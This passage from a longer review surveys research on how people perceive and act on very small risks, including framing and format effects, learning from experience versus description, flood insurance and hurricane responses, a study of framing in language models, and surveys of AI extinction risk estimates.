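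Splitting a risk into stages has a similar effect. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents thought a certain loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80 percent chance of losing 100, but they preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 percent chance of losing 100. The experimenters then described the smaller risks in two stages. There was a 10 percent chance that a particular virus carried the disease. If it did, one option meant a certain loss of 75 lives and the other an 80 percent chance of losing 100. As in Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game for prizes, respondents ignored the first stage and chose as though the 75 deaths were certain. Tversky and Kahneman called this the *pseudocertainty effect*.

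### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

The same probability can appear as 0.1 percent, 1 in 1,000 or 10 in 10,000. Psychologists have found that people respond differently to such formats, though mostly in studies of much larger probabilities.

Frequencies can make a risk seem more serious than percentages do. In 2000, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient who might become violent. More refused when told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence than when told that the patient had a 20 percent chance of doing so. One explanation is that "20 of every 100" brings to mind people committing violent acts, while a percentage describes one patient who is unlikely to be violent.

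People may also pay more attention to the number of cases (the numerator) than to the number of people or chances (the denominator). In 1997, Yamagishi found that students rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. Denes-Raj and Epstein had found a similar pattern in 1994, when many people who wanted to draw a red jelly bean chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. Some of them knew the odds were worse but felt seven beans gave them more chances.

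In 2011, Pighin and colleagues found that people judged a medical risk to be larger when they read it as "1 in X" than when they read the same risk with a larger numerator and denominator. If only the numerator mattered, "1 in X" would have made the risk seem smaller. Sirota and colleagues later confirmed the effect but found it small. The "1" may lead readers to picture a single person, perhaps themselves.

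The "1 in X" format also makes risks harder to compare, because X gets larger as the risk gets smaller. In 1999, Grimes and Snively found that patients were better at identifying the larger of two risks when they read them as rates per 1,000 than as 1 in 112 and 1 in 384. A table that gives one system's chance of failure as 1 in 1,000 and another's as 1 in 3,000 could confuse readers in the same way.

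These findings do not show that one format always makes risks seem larger. If 1 in 1,000 is rewritten as 10 in 10,000, the larger numerator would raise the perceived risk by giving readers more cases to imagine, but losing the "1 in X" format would lower it.

### One exposure or a lifetime

A small risk can become substantial if people face it repeatedly. If the probability of a disaster is *p* in each period and the periods are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in *n* periods is

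1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a yearly risk of 0.001, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.999^50 = 0.0488, or about 4.9 percent.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein applied this reasoning to seat belts in 1978. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about 1 in 3.5 million per car trip and the chance of a disabling injury at about 1 in 100,000. Over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips, those risks grow to about 1 percent and 33 percent. People who read the lifetime figures said they were more willing to wear seat belts, and more supportive of laws requiring them, than people who read the figures for a single trip. The study did not measure whether participants later wore seat belts.

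The result is hard to explain with probability weighting. On the 1992 curve for losses, a yearly risk of 0.001 gets a weight 8.4 times its probability, while a 50-year risk of 0.0488 gets a weight only about 2.3 times its probability. If people value costs and losses in proportion to their size, they should therefore find a precaution more worthwhile when they consider one year at a time, because the 50-year description also multiplies its cost by 50. The seat-belt result makes more sense if people ignore the tiny risk of a single trip and notice the risk only when it is combined over many trips.

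People often do not combine separate decisions unless someone does it for them. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 150 people made two choices on the same page, one between a certain gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a certain loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together these amount to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair offers the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750, so it is $10 better either way. When the experimenters combined the amounts for a new group, all 86 people chose the better pair.

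An organisation that decides each year whether to keep a risky system running could likewise accept 50 small risks without considering the total. But a fair long-run description must also include the total benefit. In the release example, 50 years of operation would bring 50 times the expected benefit and 50 times the expected loss, as long as the organisation could keep operating after a disaster.

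### Making tiny risks comparable

People who see a single very small probability may have little idea whether it is large or small for that kind of risk. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman asked people about a chemical plant that might release a toxic substance. Different groups read that the risk of death for someone living nearby was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. The groups given only the probability judged the plant about equally safe, although the largest risk was 100 times the smallest.

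Each group saw only one of the three probabilities, though people who saw all three side by side could presumably have ranked them. A brief comparison with another risk did little to help people distinguish between the probabilities. They did so only when they read fuller descriptions of car-accident risks at different points on the scale, which gave them familiar situations to compare with the plant.

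That insensitivity can lead to wrong decisions when the possible loss is very large. If the disaster in the release example cost 8 million instead of 8,000, the expected loss would be 80 at a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 0.8 at a probability of 1 in 10 million. The ordinary benefit of 10 lies between these two losses. If expected value is the standard, a manager who reacts the same way to both probabilities will make the wrong decision in one case.

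### Vivid outcomes

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that people attend less to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked how much people would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting an electric shock. People offered far more to avoid losing the money when the chance was 99 percent than when it was 1 percent, but only a little more to avoid the shock. They would pay a good deal to avoid even a 1 percent chance of the shock, as though they disliked the mere possibility.

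If this applies to catastrophes, a vivid account of a disaster could make readers worry almost as much about a one-in-a-million chance as about a one-in-a-thousand chance. However, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov argued in 2010 that people can multiply $20 by a probability but have no number to multiply for a shock. The difference between shocks and money might then come from the lack of a number instead of the strength of the feeling.

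Later results are mixed. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz reported in 2014 that people paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between drugs with unpleasant side effects than when choosing between equivalent losses of money. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also found that most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had a 1 percent chance. In a second project, published in 2018, Klein and colleagues repeated this choice in many laboratories and did not find the switch.

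### Wording and human extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare three futures, one with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent deaths or the one between 80 percent deaths and extinction. Only a minority chose the second, so most did not regard extinction as uniquely bad.

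More people chose the second difference when the species at risk was zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. Both changes draw attention away from individual human deaths. More people also chose it when reminded to consider the long-term consequences. When participants read that the survivors' descendants would have a very long and very good future, a clear majority judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

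Not all of these are strictly framing effects. The version with a good future adds a fact about what extinction would destroy, so it poses a different problem. The reminder is closer to a pure change of frame, since a long future was already possible in the original question. Its effect suggests that many people had left the distant future out of their comparison.

### Language models and prompts

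*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) also tested whether language models choose differently depending on whether a prompt describes gains or losses. Payne used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its extended "thinking" mode. Each prompt offered three options with the same expected value: a safe option, one with a 50 percent chance of success, and one with a 25 percent chance. Payne wrote new scenarios so that the models could not just repeat answers from their training data, and ran every scenario 25 times with each model and each frame. The table shows how often the models together chose the safe option.

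| Scenario | Gain frame (%) | Loss frame (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8 | 8.0 |
| Border dispute | 67.5 | 25.2 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6 | 24.2 |
| Business merger | 62.4 | 65.6 |
| Trade route | 82.1 | 88.0 |
| Career change | 41.6 | 87.2 |

In the first four rows, the models took more risk in the loss frame, as people do in the disease problem. The loss frame made little difference overall in the merger and trade-route scenarios, and it made all five models more cautious in the career scenario. Translation also affected their choices. In the gain frame of the border dispute, the models chose the safe option 67.5 percent of the time in English but only 40.0 percent in French.

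Payne concludes that the models have absorbed human attitudes to risk from language, and that these attitudes vary with the subject. But his frames often changed the situation as well as the wording. In the gain frame of the championship game, the score was tied with two minutes left. In the loss frame, the team was 15 points behind, and the safe option would only stop the opponent from adding half a point to its lead. A coach who wants to win has good reason to take a bigger risk when far behind, so this effect, the largest in the table, does not show that the models violated invariance. The French version is a better test of wording because it translates the same dispute.

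Payne found little connection between how often a model calculated expected values in its explanations and how much the frame affected its choices. In the championship game, the reasoning model o3 showed almost as large a framing effect as GPT-4o. The effect disappeared when Payne gave these two models the choices in purely mathematical notation, with no story.

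## Experiments on learning about rare events from experience

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people read the probabilities before they chose. Outside the laboratory, people often learn about a risk by taking it and seeing what happens. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that as many as 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever. The doctor also remembers many vaccinations, few or none of which led to a fever, so the parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine even though they accept the same figure.

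When people read the probability of a rare event, they tend to choose as if the event were more likely than it is, but when they learn about it by sampling outcomes, they tend to choose as if it were less likely. This difference is called the *description–experience gap*.

### Reading about a gamble or sampling it

Hertwig and colleagues gave each of 100 students in Israel three of six problems. Half the students read a description of the options. The other half saw two unmarked buttons on a screen, and each press showed a payoff drawn at random from the option behind that button. These draws cost nothing and paid nothing. Students could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money.

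The table shows how many people chose the option containing the rare event, which Hertwig and colleagues defined as an event with a probability of 20 percent or less.

| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Chose it after reading (%) | Chose it after sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36 | 72 |
| 80% chance of losing 4 (rare event: losing nothing) | Lose 3 for certain | 72 | 44 |
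| 80% chance of winning 4 (rare event: winning nothing) | Win 3 for certain | 36 | 88 |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48 | 20 |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64 | 44 |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64 | 12 |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if sampling led students to give the rare event less weight. In the top-row problem, which most resembles a rare disaster, sampling doubled the share of students who took the risk.

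Most students sampled little, with a median of 15 presses per problem, divided about equally between the buttons. When one option had a 10 percent chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. What students saw also affected their choices. In the problem with a possible loss of 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

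Recent draws seemed to count for more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. Giving more weight to recent draws would further reduce the influence of a rare event, because it is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes a person has seen.

### How large the gap is

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled 80 datasets from experiments of this kind and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, much less than the original 36.

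The gap differed greatly between types of problem. When one option paid a guaranteed amount, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap nearly disappeared on the same measure, although two studies supplied more than half of those choices. In the release example, withholding is a guaranteed option if it yields 0 whatever happens, but a risky one if it leaves the rival's system in use. The evidence for a gap is therefore stronger in the first case.

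Wulff and colleagues also confirmed that people stop sampling early. The median was 20 draws across both options, and in 36 percent of trials people missed at least one possible outcome. People who had missed an outcome picked the option with the better average in their own sample a median of 89 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for people who had seen every outcome. Much of what looks like indifference to rare events may be a reasonable response to a sample that didn't contain them.

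### Separating the causes

A person who learns about a rare event by sampling outcomes differs in several ways from one who reads its probability. The sample may under-represent the event. The person sampling doesn't know the true probability and may dislike that uncertainty. They also see a sequence of outcomes instead of a percentage, and have to remember it.

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separated these causes in an experiment with 198 people. Each gamble was a virtual deck of cards in two colours, one for each payoff. One group read the percentage of each colour. A second group turned over all 40 cards, knew they had seen every card, and had a record of the cards on the screen when they chose. Both groups had the same information, so any difference between their choices would come from how the likelihood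 was represented.

The other groups each faced one further change. Some turned over all 40 cards but had no record, which tested memory. Some had the record but did not know they had seen the whole deck, which tested attitudes to unknown probabilities. Others, also unaware of the deck's size, turned over only 18 cards, so their samples could not match the true proportions.

Cubitt and colleagues first counted how often people chose as though they overweighted the rare event. The sampling groups together made such choices 9.35 percentage points less often than the readers, close to the average that Wulff and colleagues had found. The only cause with a statistically significant effect by itself was a sample in which the rare event appeared less often than its probability implied.

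They then offered people a series of certain sums in place of each gamble and used the answers to estimate decision weights. The table gives the median weights for two events that each had a true probability of 0.025. One is winning £16 in a gamble that usually pays nothing, and the other is winning nothing in a gamble that usually pays £16.

| How people learned about the gamble | Weight on the rare win | Weight on the rare failure to win |
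|---|---|---|
| Read the percentages | 0.096 | 0.157 |
| All 40 cards, with a record, told it was the whole deck | 0.041 | 0.102 |
| All 40 cards, no record | 0.019 | 0.107 |
| All 40 cards, with a record, not told it was the whole deck | 0.048 | 0.151 |
| 18 cards, rare event under-represented | 0.012 | 0.001 |

Only one card in 40 had the rare colour, so under-representation in the bottom row means that people never saw that card. They gave the failure almost no weight, even though they knew what both colours would pay. People who saw all 40 cards gave the same failure a weight of at least four times its true probability.

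So most of the gap disappears when the sample matches the true probabilities. The simple count of choices no longer differed significantly, but people without a record still gave unlikely wins less decision weight than readers did. They may have remembered the sample poorly or been uneasy about relying on memory. Representation and unknown probabilities had no clear effect of their own. For rare failures to win, which are closer to disasters, none of the groups with accurate samples differed significantly from the readers. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

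Other evidence suggests that sampling error explains less of the gap. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explained the gap, but Barron and Ursino replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that it did not explain all of it. Wulff and colleagues looked at trials where the frequency in a person's sample was within a tenth of the true probability. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such trials to analyse. Imperfect memory could account for some of the remaining gap, because the usual sampling experiment provides no record of past draws.

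It is less clear that people who learn by sampling underweight the rare events they have seen. Of the analyses Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 found that people underweight rare events learned from experience and 14 found that they overweight them. A person may give a rare event more weight than its frequency in her sample warrants and still act as though it were less likely than it is, because she has rarely encountered it.

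### What a record without incidents can show

Organisations also learn from samples. The 100 clean releases in the earlier example were weak evidence about a rare disaster, and even a much longer record can mislead. If an event has probability *p* per trial, the chance that it never occurs in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 0.496 when *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 700. About half the organisations that ran this risk 700 times would therefore never have seen the event.

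The same formula gives an upper bound on the probability. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the probability were any higher, at least one incident would occur more than 95 percent of the time.

| Trials without a disaster | Chance of this record if *p* = 0.001 | Approximate 95% upper bound on *p* |
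|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.03 |
| 700 | 50% | 0.0043 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.001 |

After 700 clean releases, the organisation can therefore rule out a probability of disaster much above 0.0043. Each release would be worth about −24 at that probability and nearly 10 if disaster were impossible, so the organisation still cannot tell whether releasing is a good gamble or a terrible one.

A clean record is far better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Seven hundred trials without an incident are more than 500 times as likely when the probability of an incident is 1 in 1,000 as when it is 1 in 100, but less than twice as likely when it is 1 in 10,000 as when it is 1 in 1,000. An organisation with such a record will need other evidence to judge whether its risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

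Small samples can lead some organisations to underestimate a risk and others to overestimate it. Of the organisations that ran the 0.001 risk 700 times, the half that had a disaster would have seen a rate of at least 1 in 700, which is higher than the true rate of 1 in 1,000. But if a disaster closes the organisation, only those that had none remain to make the next decision, and all of them have seen a rate of zero.

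The calculation also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. If each new system is more powerful than the last, or people use it in new ways, the earlier releases are weaker evidence about the next one than 3/*n* implies.

### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

People who have taken a risk without harm may also be warned about it. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether the order of safe experience and warning matters. Participants chose between two buttons 100 times. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, but with a probability of 0.001 it lost $15. The risky button had the higher expected value, about 11.5 cents.

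Everyone received a warning that stated the exact probability and size of the loss. Half received it before they began and half after 50 choices, with a note that the risk had been there from the start. Fifty safe outcomes could teach participants at most a little about the risk, and nothing if they believed the warning. Whether the warning came before or after those outcomes should not matter under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

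The table shows how often people chose the risky button in the last 50 trials, when both groups had received the warning.

| Version of the experiment | Early warning (%) | Late warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the payoffs of both buttons after each choice | 53 | 80 |
| The same, with any loss postponed until the end | 46 | 71 |

In an initial version, people saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. The late group took the risk 19 percentage points more often than the early group, but the difference was only marginally significant. Showing both payoffs gave the two groups the same evidence, so people in the early group could learn how well the risky button usually paid even when they avoided it.

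Habit explains part of the difference between people warned early and those warned late. People tended to repeat their recent choices, and those warned late had spent 50 trials pressing the risky button. Barron and colleagues estimated that this history explained about 80 percent of the difference immediately after the late warning, but only 10 to 30 percent over all the remaining trials. The rest came from a lasting difference in willingness to take the risk, which they attribute to people giving the early warning more weight.

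An early warning lost its advantage in another version of the experiment, where participants only watched 50 pairs of outcomes before they started choosing. The timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even those who read it first chose the risky button 77 percent of the time. A new manager who takes over after a long period without accidents may therefore be as reassured by that record as the people who managed through it.

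Barron and colleagues point to a similar pattern with Cisapride, a stomach drug that American regulators required to carry a strong warning in 1995. Use fell by 17 percent among first-time users but rose by 2 percent among repeat users. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because repeat users already knew the drug suited them and so may have had better reasons to continue.

The experiments suggest that a new warning will change an organisation's decisions less after a clean record than it would have at the outset. The record seldom justifies this difference. If the probability of disaster is 0.001 on each trial, there is a 95 percent chance that fifty trials in a row will be safe, so such a run is hardly evidence against a warning that gives that figure.

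The people warned late did not necessarily choose badly, because the risky button paid more on average. When Barron and colleagues described both buttons fully to a separate group and asked for a decision covering all 100 plays, only about a quarter of the plays went to the risky one. The early warning thus brought people closer to what they would choose from a complete description. We can't tell from these choices whether that description reveals people's real preferences or leads them to overweight the loss.

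### Cents, students and fast clicks

The largest loss in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues was 64 cents, and Cubitt and colleagues' participants could not lose money. The rarest event in either experiment had a probability of 2.5 percent. Barron and colleagues used the same probability as the release example, but the loss was $15 and participants went home with about $21 in most versions. In most versions, their results also exclude the few participants who incurred the loss.

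Olschewski et al. (2023, *The future of decisions from experience*) note that most research uses a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and see the results as numbers. A participant can make 100 such choices in under half an hour. An organisation that releases two systems a year would need 350 years to collect 700 trials, but it has much more time to study each one. It can also learn from other organisations' failures, whereas participants in these experiments could not learn from the failures of others.

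## Field data on insurance, markets and disasters

Homeowners and company managers have far more at stake than participants in laboratory experiments, and they can see floods and hurricanes strike others. Researchers can observe what these homeowners and managers buy or hold in response, but usually not what they believe about the risk.

### Paying nothing or paying too much

In a laboratory insurance market, the experimenter at least knows the true odds. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 0.01 to 0.9. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 0.01. At that probability the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid much more.

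McClelland and colleagues next raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 0.01. The bids split in the same way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds. Fifty rounds give little experience of such a rare loss, since a person would have had about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it if the rounds were independent.

Kahneman and Tversky had also observed that people either ignore very low probabilities or give them too much weight. A single weighting curve for everyone can't describe both groups.

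People still seem to split over insuring against unlikely losses when the sums are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large amounts of money and very small probabilities of loss, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more.

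People may pay nothing for insurance for several reasons. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation it offers is that people do not protect themselves against a loss if its probability is below some threshold. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest instead that people have to spend time or money to find out how likely a rare loss is, which can put them off insuring. If so, someone who never buys insurance may not have a distorted decision weight.

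### Flood insurance after a flood

Home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate flood policy. The federal government sets the price, which stays almost the same after a flood, so price is unlikely to explain a rise in sales after one.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined records of all these policies with records of floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration. For 1990 to 2007, he could also identify which communities in a flooded county had suffered damage to public property. He compared each community's policies per person with the figure for the year before the flood, using other communities in the same state to adjust for statewide changes.

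Policies per person rose by 8 percent in the year of a flood and were 9 percent above their earlier level a year later. A community of constant size with 100 policies before the flood would have had about 109 a year after it. The increase then shrank, and after nine years it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Costlier floods had about the same effect as less costly ones, and the same rise and decline occurred when another flood hit the same community.

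### How much one flood should change a belief

A flood can draw attention to a risk, but it is also evidence about how large the risk is. Buying insurance afterwards is therefore not necessarily an overreaction. To separate the two, Gallagher worked out how much a homeowner who knew the community's full flood history should learn from one more flood. If there have been *S* floods in *t* years, this homeowner's estimate of the yearly probability is

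(*S* + α) / (*t* + α + β),

where α and β represent the homeowner's starting belief.

To illustrate the formula, we can ignore the starting belief and imagine two counties that have each had 8 floods in 50 years. The next year, only one floods. Its estimated yearly chance of a flood becomes 9/51, or 17.6 percent, while the other's becomes 8/51, or 15.7 percent. If neither floods in the following ten years, the gap narrows only from 2.0 to 1.6 percentage points. A well-informed homeowner's estimate should therefore rise a little after a flood, and most of that rise should last.

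Gallagher simulated such homeowners using floods since 1958. Their beliefs rose less than insurance purchases did and declined more slowly. A model that gave older floods less weight fitted the purchases better. If each year counts 80 percent as much as the year after it, a long record is worth about five years of evidence. A new flood then raises the estimated chance of a flood by 20 percentage points, and less than 3 of those points remain after nine years.

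People might give old floods less weight because they forget them, or because they judge the risk by how easily they can recall a flood. New residents may also never have heard about floods before they arrived. Gallagher found that a model in which people know only about floods since they moved in, and weight them all equally, could also match the pattern. His evidence on migration is mixed. The rise in insurance faded faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with many new arrivals did not respond more strongly to floods.

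The results are evidence that homeowners do not use the full flood record, but not that they buy too much insurance after a flood. People who give less weight to past floods will usually underestimate the risk, so insurance purchases may be closer to the right level just after a flood than before it.

### Floods on the local news

Gallagher also found that insurance purchases rose by about 3 percent in communities that had not flooded but received the same local television stations as a flooded area. This was a third of the increase in flooded communities. Flood damage and disaster aid cannot explain the rise, because these communities had no damage and were outside the counties eligible for aid. Stations in markets with a major flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods that year as stations elsewhere.

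Television markets can stretch for more than 400 miles, as the one around Minneapolis does, and people far from a flood responded as much as people close to it. After Gallagher accounted for television, being near a flood made little difference, except in the counties just outside the flooded area.

The response was also no stronger when the flooded county was the one whose flood history most resembled the viewers' own. If viewers were learning about their own risk, they should have responded more to a flood in a similar county. This suggests that the coverage drew attention to flooding whether or not the flood was relevant to their homes. The coverage might also have made insurance easier to find out about, which would fit Kunreuther and Pauly's explanation.

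### Managers near a hurricane

In *Do managers overreact to salient risks*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) compared companies headquartered just outside a hurricane's disaster zone with companies farther away. They used the quarterly accounts of 11,948 American companies and 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each caused more than $5 billion in damage. Because companies keep cash partly to cover sudden losses, Dessaint and Matray treated a rise in cash as a sign that managers saw more risk.

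Over the following year, the neighbouring companies' cash rose by an average of 0.84 percent of their total assets relative to the distant companies. The difference peaked at 1.16 percent, or about $15 million, two quarters after the hurricane and disappeared within two years. The neighbouring companies also became more likely to mention hurricane risk in their official filings, though only by about half a percentage point, from 1.3 percent.

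Dessaint and Matray found that the actual risk had not changed, since a nearby hurricane did not make a county more likely to be hit during the next two years.

They argue that the extra cash was also far too large for the risk. A hurricane reduced the market value of the companies it struck by $14 million on average, and the neighbouring companies had about a 6 percent chance of being struck, so their expected loss was only about $0.8 million.

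But the size of a cash reserve alone does not prove that managers overreacted. To cover a $14 million loss itself, a company needs about $14 million available. Unlike an insurance premium, this money stays with the company if no hurricane comes, so the cost is what the company could have earned by using it elsewhere. On Dessaint and Matray's figures, the average increase of $11 million would have cost about $0.4 million a year in lost interest.

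Two other comparisons further support Dessaint and Matray's argument. Cash rose at the neighbouring companies by about twice as much as it fell at the companies that were hit, although insurance payments may have made that fall smaller. An additional dollar of cash normally raised a company's market value by 72 cents, but the increase was 29 cents smaller for neighbouring companies than for the comparison companies. Dessaint and Matray take this smaller increase as a sign that investors thought the cash was wasted.

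The peak rise of 1.16 percent may overstate the effect. In three of the four quarters before the hurricane, the neighbouring companies already held an estimated 0.3 to 0.4 percent of assets more in cash than the comparison companies, although none of those differences was statistically significant.

### Could the managers have been learning?

As with flood insurance, the speed of the decline helps distinguish attention from learning. Dessaint and Matray imagine a manager who puts the yearly chance of a hurricane at 6 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Seeing a hurricane raises the estimate to about 7.5 percent, and a quiet year lowers it by only 0.09 percentage points. It would take more than eight quiet years to undo half the increase, but the companies' extra cash was gone after 21 months.

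A less certain manager would revise the estimate more sharply, but would still take much longer than 21 months to return to 6 percent. If uncertainty about the yearly rate follows a gamma distribution, a common choice, the return takes 1/0.06, or about 17 years, however uncertain the manager was at the start.

The managers might also have held cash for business reasons, since a hurricane could disrupt their suppliers, make it harder to borrow, or create reconstruction work they wanted to finance. But Dessaint and Matray found no significant change in neighbouring companies' sales or investment, and local banks made more business loans. The researchers also looked at companies with weaker connections to the damaged area.

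| Companies outside the disaster zone | Increase in cash (% of assets) |
|---|---|
| Neighbours with no major customer or supplier in the disaster zone | 0.90 |
| Companies one ring of counties farther out, about 80 miles from the nearest affected county | 0.48 |
| Companies elsewhere that a hurricane hit hard at some point in the study period, on average 444 miles away | 0.66 |

The middle result is only marginally significant, but damage to the local economy does not easily explain the last one. Dessaint and Matray also report that American companies at risk from earthquakes increased their cash holdings after violent earthquakes in other countries.

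Companies responded about 10 percent less to their second nearby hurricane than to their first, and hardly at all from the third onwards. This is evidence against a business explanation, because each hurricane should disrupt the local economy. The decline fits the idea that repeated events attract less attention, but it also fits learning, since a manager would have less to learn from a third hurricane than from the first. The rapid return to normal is therefore better evidence against learning. In the flooded communities Gallagher studied, however, insurance rose and declined in the same way after repeated floods, perhaps because some residents were new each time.

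### Investors near a disaster

Professional investors may react to nearby disasters too. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared fund managers inside a major disaster region with managers farther away. Both groups could buy shares in companies from the disaster zone, but the nearby managers avoided them much more. The difference shrank with time and with distance from the disaster.

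Damage to a company affects nearby and distant fund managers' investments in its shares equally, so it can't explain why the two groups treat the same shares differently. But nearby managers might know more about the damage. If they did, avoiding the shares should have benefited their investors. Alok and colleagues found instead that avoiding them could be costly after hurricanes and tornadoes, and they attribute the avoidance to the salience of the disaster rather than to better information.

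In *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting*, Fich and Xu (2025) studied 357,649 votes by institutional shareholders on environmental proposals at American companies from 2006 to 2020. After a hurricane struck the area where a mutual fund had its headquarters, the fund was more likely to support such proposals at companies the hurricane had not affected, so damage to those companies cannot explain the votes. But we cannot tell from the votes alone whether fund managers came to think climate risks were more likely or came to care more about the harm they cause.

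### Neglected risk before 2008

If a disaster makes people pay attention to a risk, they may have been neglecting it beforehand. Dessaint and Matray found that companies at risk from hurricanes did not usually hold more cash than others when the probability of a disaster was below about 10 to 15 percent. These companies may have been neglecting the risk, or they may have found it too costly to adjust their reserves for such a small one.

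Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny's model of neglected risk offers a similar account of the investors who sold in the 2008 financial crisis, but this account is harder to test than one of how people respond to hurricanes. Investors who had considered a severe recession but thought it extremely unlikely would also have sold when one began. No comparable group of investors missed the bad news, and there is no long record of similar crises from which to calculate what investors should have believed in 2006.

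## Surveys on catastrophic risk from AI

Researchers have little behaviour to observe for catastrophes caused by AI, unlike for floods and hurricanes, so they have collected thousands of stated probabilities, mostly from people who have no decision to make. The answers depend on how the researchers ask. In one case, the median was 600,000 times lower when people from the same sample answered in a different format.

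### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Williams reports, in a post written with the institute, that 169 forecasters took part, 80 of them experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, using some of the same questions.

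In a follow-up, the institute gave people from this public sample about ten examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance). It then asked them to estimate the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The table shows the median answers.

| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
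| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

If the disaster in the release example had a 2 percent probability, releasing would be worth about −150. At 1 in 30 million, it would be worth almost 10. Overweighting small probabilities would shrink the difference between the two answers but leave most of it. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, 2 percent still gets about 9,000 times the weight of 1 in 30 million.

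The follow-up changed both the response format and the examples, so we can't tell which lowered the answers. Most percentages in everyday life lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks only that extinction is very unlikely may write 2 percent. A list of rare events could lead the same person to give a tiny number. In the chemical-plant experiment, a brief comparison did little to help people judge a probability they had been given, but here respondents had to produce the probability themselves.

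Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they were only trying to say that, neither their percentage nor their odds should be used to calculate expected value.

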